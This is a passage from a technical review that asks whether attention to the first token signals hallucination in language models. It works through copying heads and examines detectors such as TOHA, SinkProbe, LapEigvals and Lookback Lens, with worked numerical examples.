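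The entropy of the rescaled weights measures how spread out the remaining attention is. But if the first token has 0.99 of the attention, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 100, which makes tiny differences between them look important.

### How to carry out a sound measurement

Anyone with a model whose weights are public could test the hypothesis as follows:

1. Choose a set of questions with known answers, and use the same template and system prompt for all of them. Print the first few tokens of each input to check for missing or duplicate BOS markers and for padding.
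2. Generate and save an answer to each question, one at a time. Label it correct or incorrect without looking at the attention weights.
3. Run each prompt and its answer through the model together, with a routine that returns the weights. The causal mask ensures that they match those from generation, apart from rounding. Check that A(1, 1) is 1 and that each row sums to 1, unless the model has learned sinks.
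4. In every head, take the first column from row P to row P + R − 1. Exclude layers whose window cannot reach the first token.
5. Save the value at each step, the mean over the answer, the share of any other sinks and the entropy of the rescaled remainder.
6. Calculate the AUROC of the plain average over heads. Then do the same for answer length and for the entropy of the model's output probabilities, and check whether first-token attention still separates right from wrong answers when these are similar.
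7. If individual heads look promising, choose them on one set of questions and test them on another. Among 1,024 heads with no real signal, about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

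## Do unsupported answers draw more attention to the first token?

Unsupported answers probably draw more attention to the first token in some attention heads. The most plausible mechanism is that copying heads attend to the first token when they find nothing to copy. The closest experimental evidence comes from Bazarova and colleagues' hallucination detector, TOHA, but they did not report how often its heads attended to the first token in hallucinated answers or how large the difference from supported answers was.

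### A copying head with nothing to copy

Suppose a passage mentions a doctor named Clara Voss, and a model answering a question about it has just written "Clara". A copying head at that position attends to the token that followed the earlier "Clara" and raises the probability of "Voss". Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in two-layer transformers in 2021. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Voss" also contains the information that "Clara" came before it. The copying head, in a later layer, compares the current token with this information at each earlier position.

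If the passage never mentions Clara, no record matches. Bazarova and colleagues state that the head then attends to the first token instead, and they credit this to Elhage and colleagues.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a copying head can attend to 100 positions. The first token scores 6, a matching token scores 9, and the other 98 tokens score 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 403 for the first token, 8,103 for the match and 98 for all the rest together. The softmax therefore gives 5% of the attention to the first token and 94% to the match. If there is no match, 99 tokens score 0, and the first token's share is

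403 / (403 + 99) ≈ 0.80

The first token gets more attention only because the match is lost. A weak match causes a smaller increase. If the matching token scores 6 instead of 9, it and the first token each get about 45% of the attention.

This mechanism gives much stronger support to version (b) of the hypothesis, that first-token attention rises only in certain heads, than to version (a), that its average over all heads rises. If 20 of a model's 1,024 heads behaved as in the example and the rest did not change, the average would rise by only 0.015.

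### When the share misleads

A missing match is not the same as uncertainty, and a match does not guarantee a correct answer. Under the assumptions of the example, four situations produce only two values:

| Situation | First token's share | Match's share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head copies the right word from the passage | 0.05 | 0.94 | Right |
| Nothing matches and the model guesses | 0.80 | none | Probably wrong |
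| Nothing matches, but the model knows the answer from training | 0.80 | none | Right |
| The head copies the wrong word from the passage | 0.05 | 0.94 | Wrong |

If someone asks a model for the capital of France without supplying a passage, the model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". An attention head that copies words from the prompt has no "Paris" to copy, so its attention goes to the first token. This high share of attention is a false sign of uncertainty. It could still be useful in retrieval-augmented generation, where software supplies documents and the model is supposed to answer from them. There, a high share might correctly indicate that the answer did not come from the documents, even if the answer is true.

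A misleading match causes the opposite error. Suppose a passage says that Anna was born in 1931 and that her sister Clara is three years younger. When asked about Clara, the model writes "Clara was born in", and a copying head matches "was born in" to the same words earlier in the passage and promotes "1931". This answer contradicts the passage, yet the first token gets only 5% of the head's attention. The correct year, 1934, does not appear in the passage, so a model that worked it out would have no match for it.

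Models can also infer a rule from a prompt and apply it to a new case. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models sums whose stated answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum to complete. They excluded any test whose answer had already appeared as the answer to an example. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were still nearly perfect after eight examples. A head that copies the token after an earlier equals sign would copy the wrong number. The prompt fully supports the answer, although it contains no earlier answer the model could repeat.

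### Which heads copy, and what they copy

To test the mechanism, researchers need to identify copying heads without looking at which answers are hallucinated. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, provide a way to do this:

1. Write a sequence of random tokens, start a new line, and repeat the sequence up to the token before the one that the model should copy.
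2. Make a corrupted version of the prompt by replacing everything in the first half with other random tokens, so that there is nothing to match.
3. Run the model on both prompts. Take one head's output at the last position of the intact prompt and insert it at the same position in the corrupted one.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct next token, and average the result over many prompts.

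If r is the correct token, the copying score of head h is the average of

P(r | corrupted prompt with h's intact output) − P(r | corrupted prompt)

A head with a high score carries enough information to restore some of the copying by itself. The same pair of prompts could also test the fallback directly. The corrupted prompt removes the match, so the first token's share of attention in a copying head should be much higher there than in the intact prompt. Feucht and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector and rescale the results to sum to 1. Their scores are not suitable for this test because this calculation shrinks the share of a first token with a short value vector.

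They also found heads that copy whole words. Many words are made up of several tokens. For example, one tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Token-copying heads attend to the next token to be copied, while word-copying heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, usually attend to the end of the word. The two groups overlapped little in the four models they studied. The word-copying heads were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while the token-copying heads were more scattered and more common in late layers.

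When Feucht and colleagues disabled token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B by replacing their outputs with averages, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still copy English words and translate. Disabling the word-copying heads instead made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly.

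These results make copying heads harder to use as a warning of unsupported answers. If a passage says "physician" and the model writes "doctor", the passage supports the answer, but a token-copying head may not find a match. Its attention to the first token could then rise just because the model changed the wording. A word-copying head might still find the match, so the two types of head could give different signals for the same paraphrase.

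Researchers describe a head as active on inputs that contain the pattern it responds to and dormant on other inputs, where it attends mostly to the first token. Copying heads fit this description, as do Gemma 7B's apostrophe head and the Llama 2 7B head that responds to code. Copying heads are better candidates for a hallucination signal because they respond to an earlier occurrence of the same text in the prompt, which often supports the answer.

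A head that attends heavily to the first token may still influence the model's answer. In Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the altered sums to three groups of heads. One group, found only in the last two layers, attended mainly to the current token and the BOS marker, yet changing the activity of these heads directly affected the answer. In such cases, the effect may come from the head's attention to the current token or to other tokens after the first.

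### How TOHA scores an answer

Bazarova and colleagues designed TOHA for retrieval-augmented generation. It measures how closely an answer is tied to the prompt, one head at a time:

1. Treat every token in the prompt and answer as a point in a graph. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight that the later one gives the earlier one, so strong attention makes a short link.
2. Set the distances between prompt tokens to zero, which in effect merges the prompt into a single point.
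3. Find the minimum spanning forest. This is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens.
4. Divide the total length by the number of answer tokens.

Suppose an answer has three tokens. The first gives 0.94 of its attention to a word in the passage, the second gives 0.80 to the BOS marker, and the third gives 0.70 to the second answer token. Each link's length is one minus its attention, so the lengths are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.30. The score is their average, about 0.19. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a looser connection to the prompt.

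The "TO" in TOHA stands for topology, the study of how shapes connect. Suppose tokens are joined whenever the distance between them is below a threshold. As the threshold rises from 0, separate groups merge until everything is connected, and the thresholds at which they merge add up to the length of the forest. Bazarova and colleagues also interpret this length as a measure of novelty, because the shortest tree connecting all the tokens grows by at most this length when the answer's tokens are added to the prompt's.

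The links start from each answer token, one position later than the attention that produced that token. Once the model has written "Voss", a copying head at that position attends to an earlier "Voss" if there is one. There will be one if the model took the name from the passage, but usually not if it invented the name. In a copying head, TOHA's score may therefore come close to measuring whether the answer's words appear in the passage.

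TOHA does not use every head. For each one, it calculates

Δ = average score of hallucinated answers − average score of supported answers

on a small labeled set. It ranks the heads by Δ, tries averaging the scores of the top one, two and so on up to ten, and keeps the number that gives the best AUROC on that set. The main experiments used 100 labeled answers for this step, but 50 worked almost as well.

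The highest-ranked heads were fairly consistent across datasets. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinated from supported answers well on all three datasets in the comparison. When Bazarova and colleagues instead ranked heads by attention entropy or two other measures, the best heads for one question-answering dataset did not carry over to another.

### How well it detected hallucinations

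The experiments covered five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. There were eight baselines. Perplexity and maximum entropy use the model's output probabilities. SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore compare several answers to the same question. HaloScope, LLM-Check and ReDeEP use internal measurements. The table compares TOHA's AUROC with that of the best baseline for two of the models:

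| Dataset | Mistral-7B: TOHA | Best baseline | Llama-2-7B: TOHA | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.68, maximum entropy | 0.65 | 0.65, maximum entropy |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.89 | 0.86, SelfCheckGPT | 0.90 | 0.76, semantic entropy |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.96 | 0.92, HaloScope | 0.87 | 0.75, EigenScore |
| CNN/DM and Recent News (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.60, maximum entropy | 0.56 | 0.60, SelfCheckGPT |
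| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.66 | 0.71, maximum entropy | 0.68 | 0.64, SelfCheckGPT |

TOHA did best on questions with short answers and was much weaker on summaries. That would make sense if it relied on literal copying, since even a faithful summary rewords its source. But the baselines also did poorly on summaries, so the task may simply be harder. On Qwen2.5-7B, TOHA had the highest AUROC on one of three datasets, at 0.80. It scored 0.69 on the other two, where SelfCheckGPT reached 0.84 and 0.74.

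The comparison favored TOHA in one respect, because Bazarova and colleagues allowed SelfCheckGPT only one additional answer per question in these results to keep running times similar. SelfCheckGPT typically uses 10 to 20. Semantic entropy and EigenScore had five answers each.

The labels may also have helped TOHA. For CoQA and SQuAD, an answer counted as supported if it matched the reference answer exactly. It counted as hallucinated if it overlapped little with the reference, contained no accepted answer, and was judged a hallucination by GPT-4o. These rules appear to leave out the answers in between, which would be the hardest to classify. Exact matches are also more likely than other correct answers to repeat the passage word for word, which is what a copying head detects. None of the eight baselines counts how many of the answer's words occur in the passage, so the results do not show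 how much TOHA improves on such a count.

The selected heads transferred between datasets. In an earlier version of the paper, heads chosen in Mistral-7B using answers from RAGTruth, which includes MS MARCO, gave an AUROC of 0.867 on CoQA. A linear probe trained on the model's internal vectors fell to 0.635 in the same test. Transfer worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B, where heads chosen on SQuAD gave 0.703 on CoQA, below the linear probe's 0.733.

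### Does TOHA depend on the first token?

Bazarova and colleagues examined the spanning forests in the selected heads and report that hallucinated answers frequently had strong attention to the BOS token, while supported answers tended to have less. The main text illustrates this with one hallucinated and one supported answer from Mistral-7B. The appendix doesn't report how many answers fit the pattern or the average attention weight for each group. In an earlier version of the paper, the illustrations were the answers with the most extreme scores in one head, so they may not be typical.

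The appendix tests whether first-token attention is informative by itself. Classifiers trained on this attention reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for classifiers trained on TOHA's scores from all heads. First-token attention contained some information about hallucination, but far less than the full pattern of links. These results are relevant only to version (c), the claim about trained detectors.

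The researchers also removed the BOS marker from the texts and calculated the scores again in the same heads. The AUROC fell in all four comparisons:

| Dataset | Model, as labeled in the paper | With the marker | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| CoQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The MS MARCO figures with the marker are close to the main results for the opposite models, so the model labels may be swapped. The original pattern is reversed at 0.32.

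Bazarova and colleagues take the drop to confirm that attention to the marker is a critical indicator of hallucination, but the fallback mechanism does not clearly predict the drop. In the example with 100 positions, an unmatched token has a link of length 0.20 to the first token. Removing only the first token from the graph would leave the unmatched token with a next-best link of length almost 1, while a matched token would keep its link of 0.06. This would make hallucinated and supported answers easier to tell apart.

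But removing the marker from the text changes the graph and can also alter attention throughout the network, because the input is unfamiliar. The experiment shows that the selected heads work as a detector only when the marker is present, but not that high attention to the marker is the feature that identifies a hallucination.

A variant of TOHA that uses four copying heads provides better support for the mechanism, because choosing the heads requires no hallucination labels:

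| Model and dataset | Heads chosen with labels | Four copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

In Llama-2-7B, the copying heads did almost as well as the heads chosen with labels. In Mistral-7B they scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower, so other heads probably contribute there. The variant shows that copying heads behave differently when an answer lacks support, but it still uses the length of the forest, so it does not measure how much of the difference comes from attention to the first token.

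### Why the scores rise despite a strong link to the prompt

TOHA's results appear contradictory. Hallucinated answers attend strongly to the BOS marker and have higher scores, but the marker is part of the prompt, so strong attention to it makes a short link and should lower the score.

The example suggests an explanation. A matched token gives 0.94 of its attention to the match, which makes a link of 0.06. An unmatched token gives 0.80 to the first token, which makes a link of 0.20. Attention to the first token lowers the score compared with having no strong link, but a true match lowers it further. If half the tokens in an answer have a match and every token attaches directly to the prompt, the score is 0.13, compared with 0.06 for an answer copied in full.

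A higher TOHA score therefore does not always mean more attention to the first token. If the same head could attend to 1,000 positions instead of 100, an unmatched token would give the first token only 0.29 of its attention, and its link would have a length of 0.71. TOHA's score would be much higher than for the shorter text, and first-token attention would be much lower, even though the token had no match in either text.

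The relationship can reverse in a head with a very strong sink. If the first token scores 8 instead of 6, again with 100 positions, it gets 0.97 of the attention when there is no match, and the link is 0.03. When there is a match that scores 9, the match gets 0.72, the first token gets 0.27, and the link is 0.28. Hallucinated answers would then have lower TOHA scores than copied ones, even though they draw far more attention to the first token. TOHA ranks heads by how much higher hallucinated answers score, so it would place this head near the bottom and miss its strong first-token signal.

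## How much do detectors built on attention sinks owe to the first token?

The first token contributes to the accuracy of detectors built on attention sinks, but other tokens do too, and the published experiments do not measure their contributions separately. SinkProbe (Binkowski et al., 2026) usually includes the first token's sink score among its inputs, but it works better with several scores from each head. Binkowski and colleagues also argue that earlier attention-based detectors implicitly depend on sinks. Of three such detectors, one ignores attention to the first token, one normally drops it, and one counts it as attention to the prompt.

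### How SinkProbe works

SinkProbe is a trained probe, so its accuracy is evidence for version (c) of the hypothesis, that first-token attention helps a detector without having a fixed direction. It works in five steps:

1. Run the prompt and answer through the model and save the attention weights of every head.
2. In each head, calculate every token's sink score, the average attention it receives from its own position and later ones.
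3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and keep the top k.
4. Join the scores from all heads in all layers into one list.
5. Train a logistic regression on these lists to predict whether an answer is a hallucination.

Logistic regression multiplies each score x by a learned coefficient β, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)))

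The tokens in the earlier four-token example have sink scores of 0.775, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.10. If k is 2, the head contributes 0.775 and 0.175. The probe does not receive the tokens' identities or positions, so its input does not directly show whether a head's highest score belongs to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker or to a newline. With k set to 10, Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads produce 6,720 scores for each answer.

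### How well it detects wrong answers

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which have 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five question-answering datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA, SQuADv2, HaluEvalQA and TruthfulQA) and two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and UMWP). Some of the UMWP problems have no answer.

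GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference and labeled it as hallucinated or not, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the answers. A hallucination in these experiments is therefore just a wrong answer. The researchers reviewed a sample of GPT-4.1's labels by hand and excluded answers that ran past the length limit or contained nothing to verify. The share of wrong answers ranged from 12% for Phi-3.5 on GSM8K to 82% for Llama-3.2-3B on SQuADv2.

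SQuADv2 normally tests reading comprehension, but its listed setting omits the passages, which is consistent with the high error rates. The model has no passage to copy from, so the mechanism that may explain TOHA's results does not readily explain SinkProbe's results on this dataset.

The comparison included six other detectors that use only attention weights:

- AttentionScore, which Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, built from each token's attention to itself, and a trained version that treats every head separately
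- LapEigvals, from the 2025 paper by Binkowski and colleagues, and a simpler variant called AttnEigvals
- Lookback Lens, from *Lookback Lens* (2024), which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer
- MTopDiv, the topological measure behind TOHA

SinkProbe had the highest average AUROC in 23 of the 28 pairings of a model with a dataset. The table gives four of its wins and all five losses:

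| Model and dataset | SinkProbe | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UMWP | 0.879 | 0.838, Lookback Lens |
| Phi-3.5, UMWP | 0.896 | 0.877, Lookback Lens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.883 | 0.874, LapEigvals and MTopDiv |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEvalQA | 0.847 | 0.846, MTopDiv |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.826, LapEigvals |
| Phi-3.5, SQuADv2 | 0.764 | 0.780, MTopDiv |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 0.811 | 0.841, Lookback Lens |
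| Phi-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.761 | 0.797, MTopDiv |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UMWP | 0.757 | 0.809, AttentionScore by head |

Most of the wins were narrow. The median margin was 1.1% of the other detector's AUROC, or about 0.01. Each figure is an average over five tests on different fifths of the data, and SinkProbe's results often varied by more than 0.01 between tests. But every detector was tested on the same fifths, so a small difference could still be consistent across tests.

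The researchers report SinkProbe's results at the best of nine values of k. If they chose k using these same scores, SinkProbe had a slight advantage over Lookback Lens, which has no such setting. None of the six other detectors uses the model's output probabilities or the length of the answer, so the comparison does not show whether SinkProbe improves on these signals, which take less compute.

SinkProbe could also succeed partly by detecting difficult questions. The experiments used one answer per question, and much of each sink score comes from the prompt's attention rows, which are the same whatever the model answers. A stricter test would sample several answers to each question and check whether the probe gives the wrong ones higher hallucination scores than the right ones.

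### One sink is not enough

The highest sink score in a head usually belongs to the BOS marker, and Binkowski and colleagues state that this score already provides a strong signal of hallucination. However, SinkProbe's AUROC rose markedly between k = 2 and k = 5. It should have been about as high at k = 1 as at larger values if the first token accounted for nearly all of the detector's performance.

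The appendix lists the best k for each pairing but shows the k = 1 scores only on plotted curves. The best k was never 1. It was 2 in two pairings, 3 in one, and at least 25 in the other 25 pairings, although small values often did nearly as well.

SinkProbe lost all three pairings in which the best k was 2 or 3. These involved GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the two smallest datasets, so the probe may have had too few examples to learn from a longer list of scores. With k = 100, Mistral-Nemo has 128,000 scores per answer, but TruthfulQA had only 813 labeled answers.

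Lower-ranked sinks are more likely to be in the answer, and they may add information for two reasons. The model may attend to these tokens differently when it is wrong. Their scores also average only the answer's attention rows, while the prompt's rows dilute the first token's score. The improvement with larger k therefore does not show that first-token attention is uninformative while the model writes its answer.

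Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, identify a class of "secondary" sinks that behave differently from the BOS marker. Earlier researchers had found sinks at other positions, but those appeared at the same layer as the BOS sink and persisted through the network in the same way.

*SAGE* (2026) reports that when models describe images, hallucinations often come within five generation steps of a sink token in the generated text. This is hard to interpret without knowing how common sink tokens are. If one appeared every ten tokens, half of all tokens would fall within five steps of the previous one by chance.

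### The probe prefers sinks with long value vectors

Binkowski and colleagues found that SinkProbe relies more on sinks with long value vectors, although it is not given their lengths. This is surprising if the first token is the main source of the signal, because that token's value vector is usually short.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) classifies sinks in vision models by the length of their value vectors. A no-op sink has a value vector whose length is at most 0.2 times the average of the others, so attending to it adds little. A broadcast sink has one whose length is at least 0.5 times that average, and the sink sends the same content to many positions.

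SinkProbe's preference could mean that it relies mainly on tokens other than the first, or that it relies on the first token in the minority of heads where that token's value vector is long. The second explanation is possible in principle, because some of the vision models have registers, extra tokens that carry no part of the image, which served as both no-op and broadcast sinks.

Either explanation would be a problem for the idea that idle heads produce the signal, because attention to a sink with a long value vector can add a lot to a head's output. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that long value vectors may cause too much mixing between positions. They associate hallucination with a shift from the input toward what the model learned in training. Attention to a first token with a short value vector should have the opposite effect, since it limits mixing.

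### Large coefficients do not show a direction

To find out which scores matter, the researchers trained SinkProbe again with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe kept 38 of 6,720 scores on GSM8K and 204 on NQ-Open. In Mistral-Nemo, it kept 510 of 12,800 on NQ-Open. They then measured each layer's importance by adding up the absolute values of its coefficients:

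I(l) = Σ |β|

The middle and final layers had the highest totals. But these totals add absolute values, so they don't show whether a higher sink score raises or lowers the predicted risk. If two heads have coefficients of +3 and −3, their combined importance is 6, but if first-token attention rises by 0.1 in both, the effects cancel out and the estimated risk does not change. The researchers checked their results with SHAP, another measure of each input's influence, but they averaged absolute values there too.

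Even the signs of a probe's coefficients would not reliably show how attention to the sink relates to hallucination. Suppose longer texts lower the sink scores in heads A and B, while hallucination raises the score only in A. A probe could give A a positive coefficient and B a negative one so that the effect of length cancels out. B's coefficient would then be negative because it corrects for length, not because more attention to the sink in B makes hallucination less likely. A simpler check is to compare the average first-token attention of right and wrong answers in each head before training a probe.

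### What eigenvalues measure in an attention table

Both *LLM-Check* and LapEigvals use eigenvalues, which are easy to calculate in this setting. An eigenvalue of a square matrix A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. A number λ is an eigenvalue exactly when the determinant of A − λI is zero, where I is the identity matrix.

The causal mask makes an attention table triangular, with only zeros to the right of the diagonal. Its first row therefore has one nonzero entry, A(1, 1), and the determinant is A(1, 1) times the determinant of what remains after removing the first row and column. The remaining table is also triangular. Repeating the step gives

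det A = A(1, 1) × A(2, 2) × … × A(T, T)

Subtracting λI changes only the diagonal, so the same rule applies:

det(A − λI) = (A(1, 1) − λ) × (A(2, 2) − λ) × … × (A(T, T) − λ)

This is zero exactly when λ equals a diagonal entry, so the eigenvalues of an attention table are the weights that tokens give to themselves.

AttnEigvals keeps the k largest eigenvalues in each head. One of them is always the first token's 1, which carries no information.

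### AttentionScore ignores the first token's column

Sriramanan and colleagues designed their detector to work without training and with a single answer. If the original model's internals are inaccessible, a user can run its text through a different open model and take the measurements there. In one head, AttentionScore is the average logarithm of the diagonal entries:

[log A(1, 1) + log A(2, 2) + … + log A(T, T)] / T

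In the four-token example, the diagonal entries are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so AttentionScore is about −1.18. The first token contributes log 1, which is zero. If the last token's weights change from (0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1) to (0.88, 0.01, 0.01, 0.1), its attention to the first token rises by 0.08, but AttentionScore stays the same because the diagonal entry is still 0.1.

Attention to the first token still affects the score indirectly. A token that gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token has at most 0.05 left for itself, so a strong sink tends to lower the score. The score is also only loosely connected to sink scores in general. A token's attention to itself is one term in its sink score, and the two are always equal only for the last token.

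Researchers disagree about whether lower or higher scores signal hallucination. According to Binkowski and colleagues, *LLM-Check* finds lower scores for hallucinated answers, and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also treats weak self-attention as a possible warning sign. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) instead associates hallucination with higher scores.

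The effect may differ between heads. In 2025 experiments by Binkowski and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B, AttentionScore summed over heads had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.59 across six datasets, while a probe given each head's score separately reached 0.75 to 0.84. Similarly, averaging first-token attention over heads might be nearly useless even if a probe could extract a signal.

### LapEigvals normally drops the first token

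LapEigvals treats each head's attention table as a graph in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. It then uses a related table called the Laplacian, which is also triangular. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are

λ(j) = S(j) − A(j, j)

Here S(j) is the sink score of token j, so the detector depends on sink scores, as its creators argue. But the first token's eigenvalue is S(1) − 1, which is never above zero, and the 2025 paper confirms that LapEigvals keeps only the k largest values. Even a very strong first-token sink therefore ranks low. For example, a BOS marker with a sink score of 0.90 has an eigenvalue of −0.10, while a newline with a sink score of 0.20 and self-attention of 0.05 has an eigenvalue of 0.15. Even an ordinary word with a sink score of 0.001 and self-attention of 0.03 ranks above the BOS marker, with an eigenvalue of about −0.03.

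This is not just a feature of the example. Let R be the total attention that all positions give to tokens other than the first, so that λ(1) = −R/T. The self-attention of the other tokens adds up to at most R. Their sink scores add up to at least R/(T − 1), because each one divides a column total by at most T − 1. Their eigenvalues therefore average at least

−R(T − 2) / (T − 1)²

This is at least −R/T because T(T − 2) is smaller than (T − 1)². The first token's eigenvalue therefore never exceeds the average of the others. The last token's eigenvalue is 0 in every text, so it ranks at least as high as the first token's.

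A small k normally leaves out the first token, although an unusual set of weights could include it. A large k can include it, and the experiments used values up to 100 on texts that were sometimes only slightly longer than 100 tokens. But LapEigvals did not need a large k. On TriviaQA, it performed better with five eigenvalues per head than AttnEigvals did with 100. In the later SinkProbe experiments, LapEigvals was at or near its best with fewer than ten.

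LapEigvals can therefore detect hallucinations well without using the first token's column directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across the six datasets, at a higher sampling temperature than in SinkProbe's tests. Some information about attention to the first token may still reach it indirectly. For example, if a head's attention to the first token rises from 0.6 to 0.8 at every later position and the other weights shrink in proportion, all the other tokens' eigenvalues halve.

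Binkowski and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers in each attention head. On TriviaQA, the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between the two in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, compared with 80% for AttentionScore. This comparison favors the eigenvalues, because counting each of the ten as a separate example made the sample ten times larger without adding any answers. Small differences therefore reached significance more easily. The test was two-sided, so the percentages do not show whether the values were higher or lower in wrong answers.

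### Lookback Lens counts the first token as context

Of the three detectors, Lookback Lens depends most directly on attention to the first token. *LEMON* (2026) describes its calculation. At each generation step, and in each head, it averages the attention to the prompt's n tokens and to the t − 1 answer tokens written so far:

P = (attention to the prompt) / n

Q = (attention to the earlier answer) / (t − 1)

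The lookback ratio is P / (P + Q). A low ratio means the model is attending mainly to its own earlier words, which Lookback Lens treats as a sign that the context may not support the next token.

The average for the prompt starts at position 1, so attention to an empty BOS marker counts as attention to the context. The effect can be large. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the model has written ten answer tokens:

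| First token | Rest of the prompt | Earlier answer | Lookback ratio | Ratio without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the head gives the passage half as much attention as in the first row, and the first token gets the difference. The lookback ratio does not change, so if idle heads move their attention from the passage to the first token when an answer lacks support, the ratio will not show it. In the third row, attention moves from the earlier answer tokens to the first token, and the ratio rises as if the model were relying more on the passage.

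Attention to the first token raises the lookback ratio, and a higher ratio is supposed to be a good sign, contrary to versions (a) and (b) of the hypothesis. But Lookback Lens trains a classifier on the ratios from many heads, using roughly 1,000 to 2,000 labeled examples, and this classifier can treat a higher ratio in any head as a bad sign instead. Retraining the classifier without position 1 would show how it uses the first token, which its accuracy alone does not.

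### The first token tested by itself

*PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested attention to the BOS marker separately in models that describe images. Three 7-billion-parameter models described 5,000 photographs, and a mentioned object counted as a hallucination if it was not on the dataset's list of objects in the photograph. For each mention, the researchers divided the attention from the object's token among the BOS marker, the image, the instruction and the earlier part of the description. They averaged over heads and trained no classifier.

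| Attention to | AUROC, all layers | AUROC, first layer | More attention suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier description | 0.848 | 0.848 | An invented object |
| Instruction | 0.835 | 0.847 | A real object |
| Image | 0.787 | 0.821 | A real object |
| BOS marker | 0.681 | 0.835 | A real object |

Attention to the BOS marker was the weakest of the four signals when the researchers averaged over all layers, and its AUROC in the Shikra model was only 0.555. The models also attended less to the marker when they invented objects, which contradicts version (a). Hoang-Xuan and colleagues ask why a model that attends little to the image attends to its own earlier words instead of a meaningless token like the BOS marker.

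The four shares sum to 1, so the marker may lose attention because the earlier description gains it, without any change in the model's confidence. The marker's share tends to fall as the text gets longer, so if models invent objects more often toward the end of a description, the marker will tend to get less attention when the model names those objects, just because they come late.

The result from the first layer makes this explanation more plausible. The model has not yet combined information from different positions when it computes that layer's attention weights, so they depend only on the tokens and their positions. They cannot reflect uncertainty computed in later layers, yet the marker's AUROC was much higher in the first layer than over the whole network. Comparing only objects mentioned at the same point in a description would show how much of the signal remains.

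## At which generation step does the signal appear?

Signs that a model will be wrong exist before it writes anything, and they usually get stronger once it has written an answer. But the studies that show this measured the model's internal vectors, its output probabilities, or how concentrated its attention was overall. None of them tracked first-token attention from step to step, so we can still only infer when its signal appears.

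Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of South Carolina, which is Columbia, and it replies, "It is Charleston, a hub for government and education." First-token attention could be informative at four moments:

| Moment | In the example | What high first-token attention could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pass over the prompt | The model reads the question | Heads that look up facts find little about the subject |
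| First answer token | "It" | The model has no answer ready, or is starting a stock phrase |
| Token that carries the fact | "Charleston" | Nothing in the text matches the model's choice |
| Tokens after the error | "a hub for government" | Nothing in the text matches the continuation |

These moments can overlap. The last attention row of the prompt pass also produces the first answer token, and if the model replies with just "Charleston", that token also contains the fact.

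Each answer token also has two attention rows that could describe it. The model computes the first to produce the token and the second one step later, at the token's own position. *AggTruth* (2025) recommends the second row because the first is the same whichever token the model picks. If a model chooses at random between "Columbia" and "Charleston", first-token attention in the first row cannot depend on the choice. That row could still reflect how unsure the model is, but only the second could reflect whether it chose the wrong token.

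### Before the answer begins

A measurement of the prompt can at best estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) estimates this risk by sampling ten answers to each question and counting the wrong ones. If three are wrong, the estimated risk is 0.3, but the prompt's attention rows cannot show which three.

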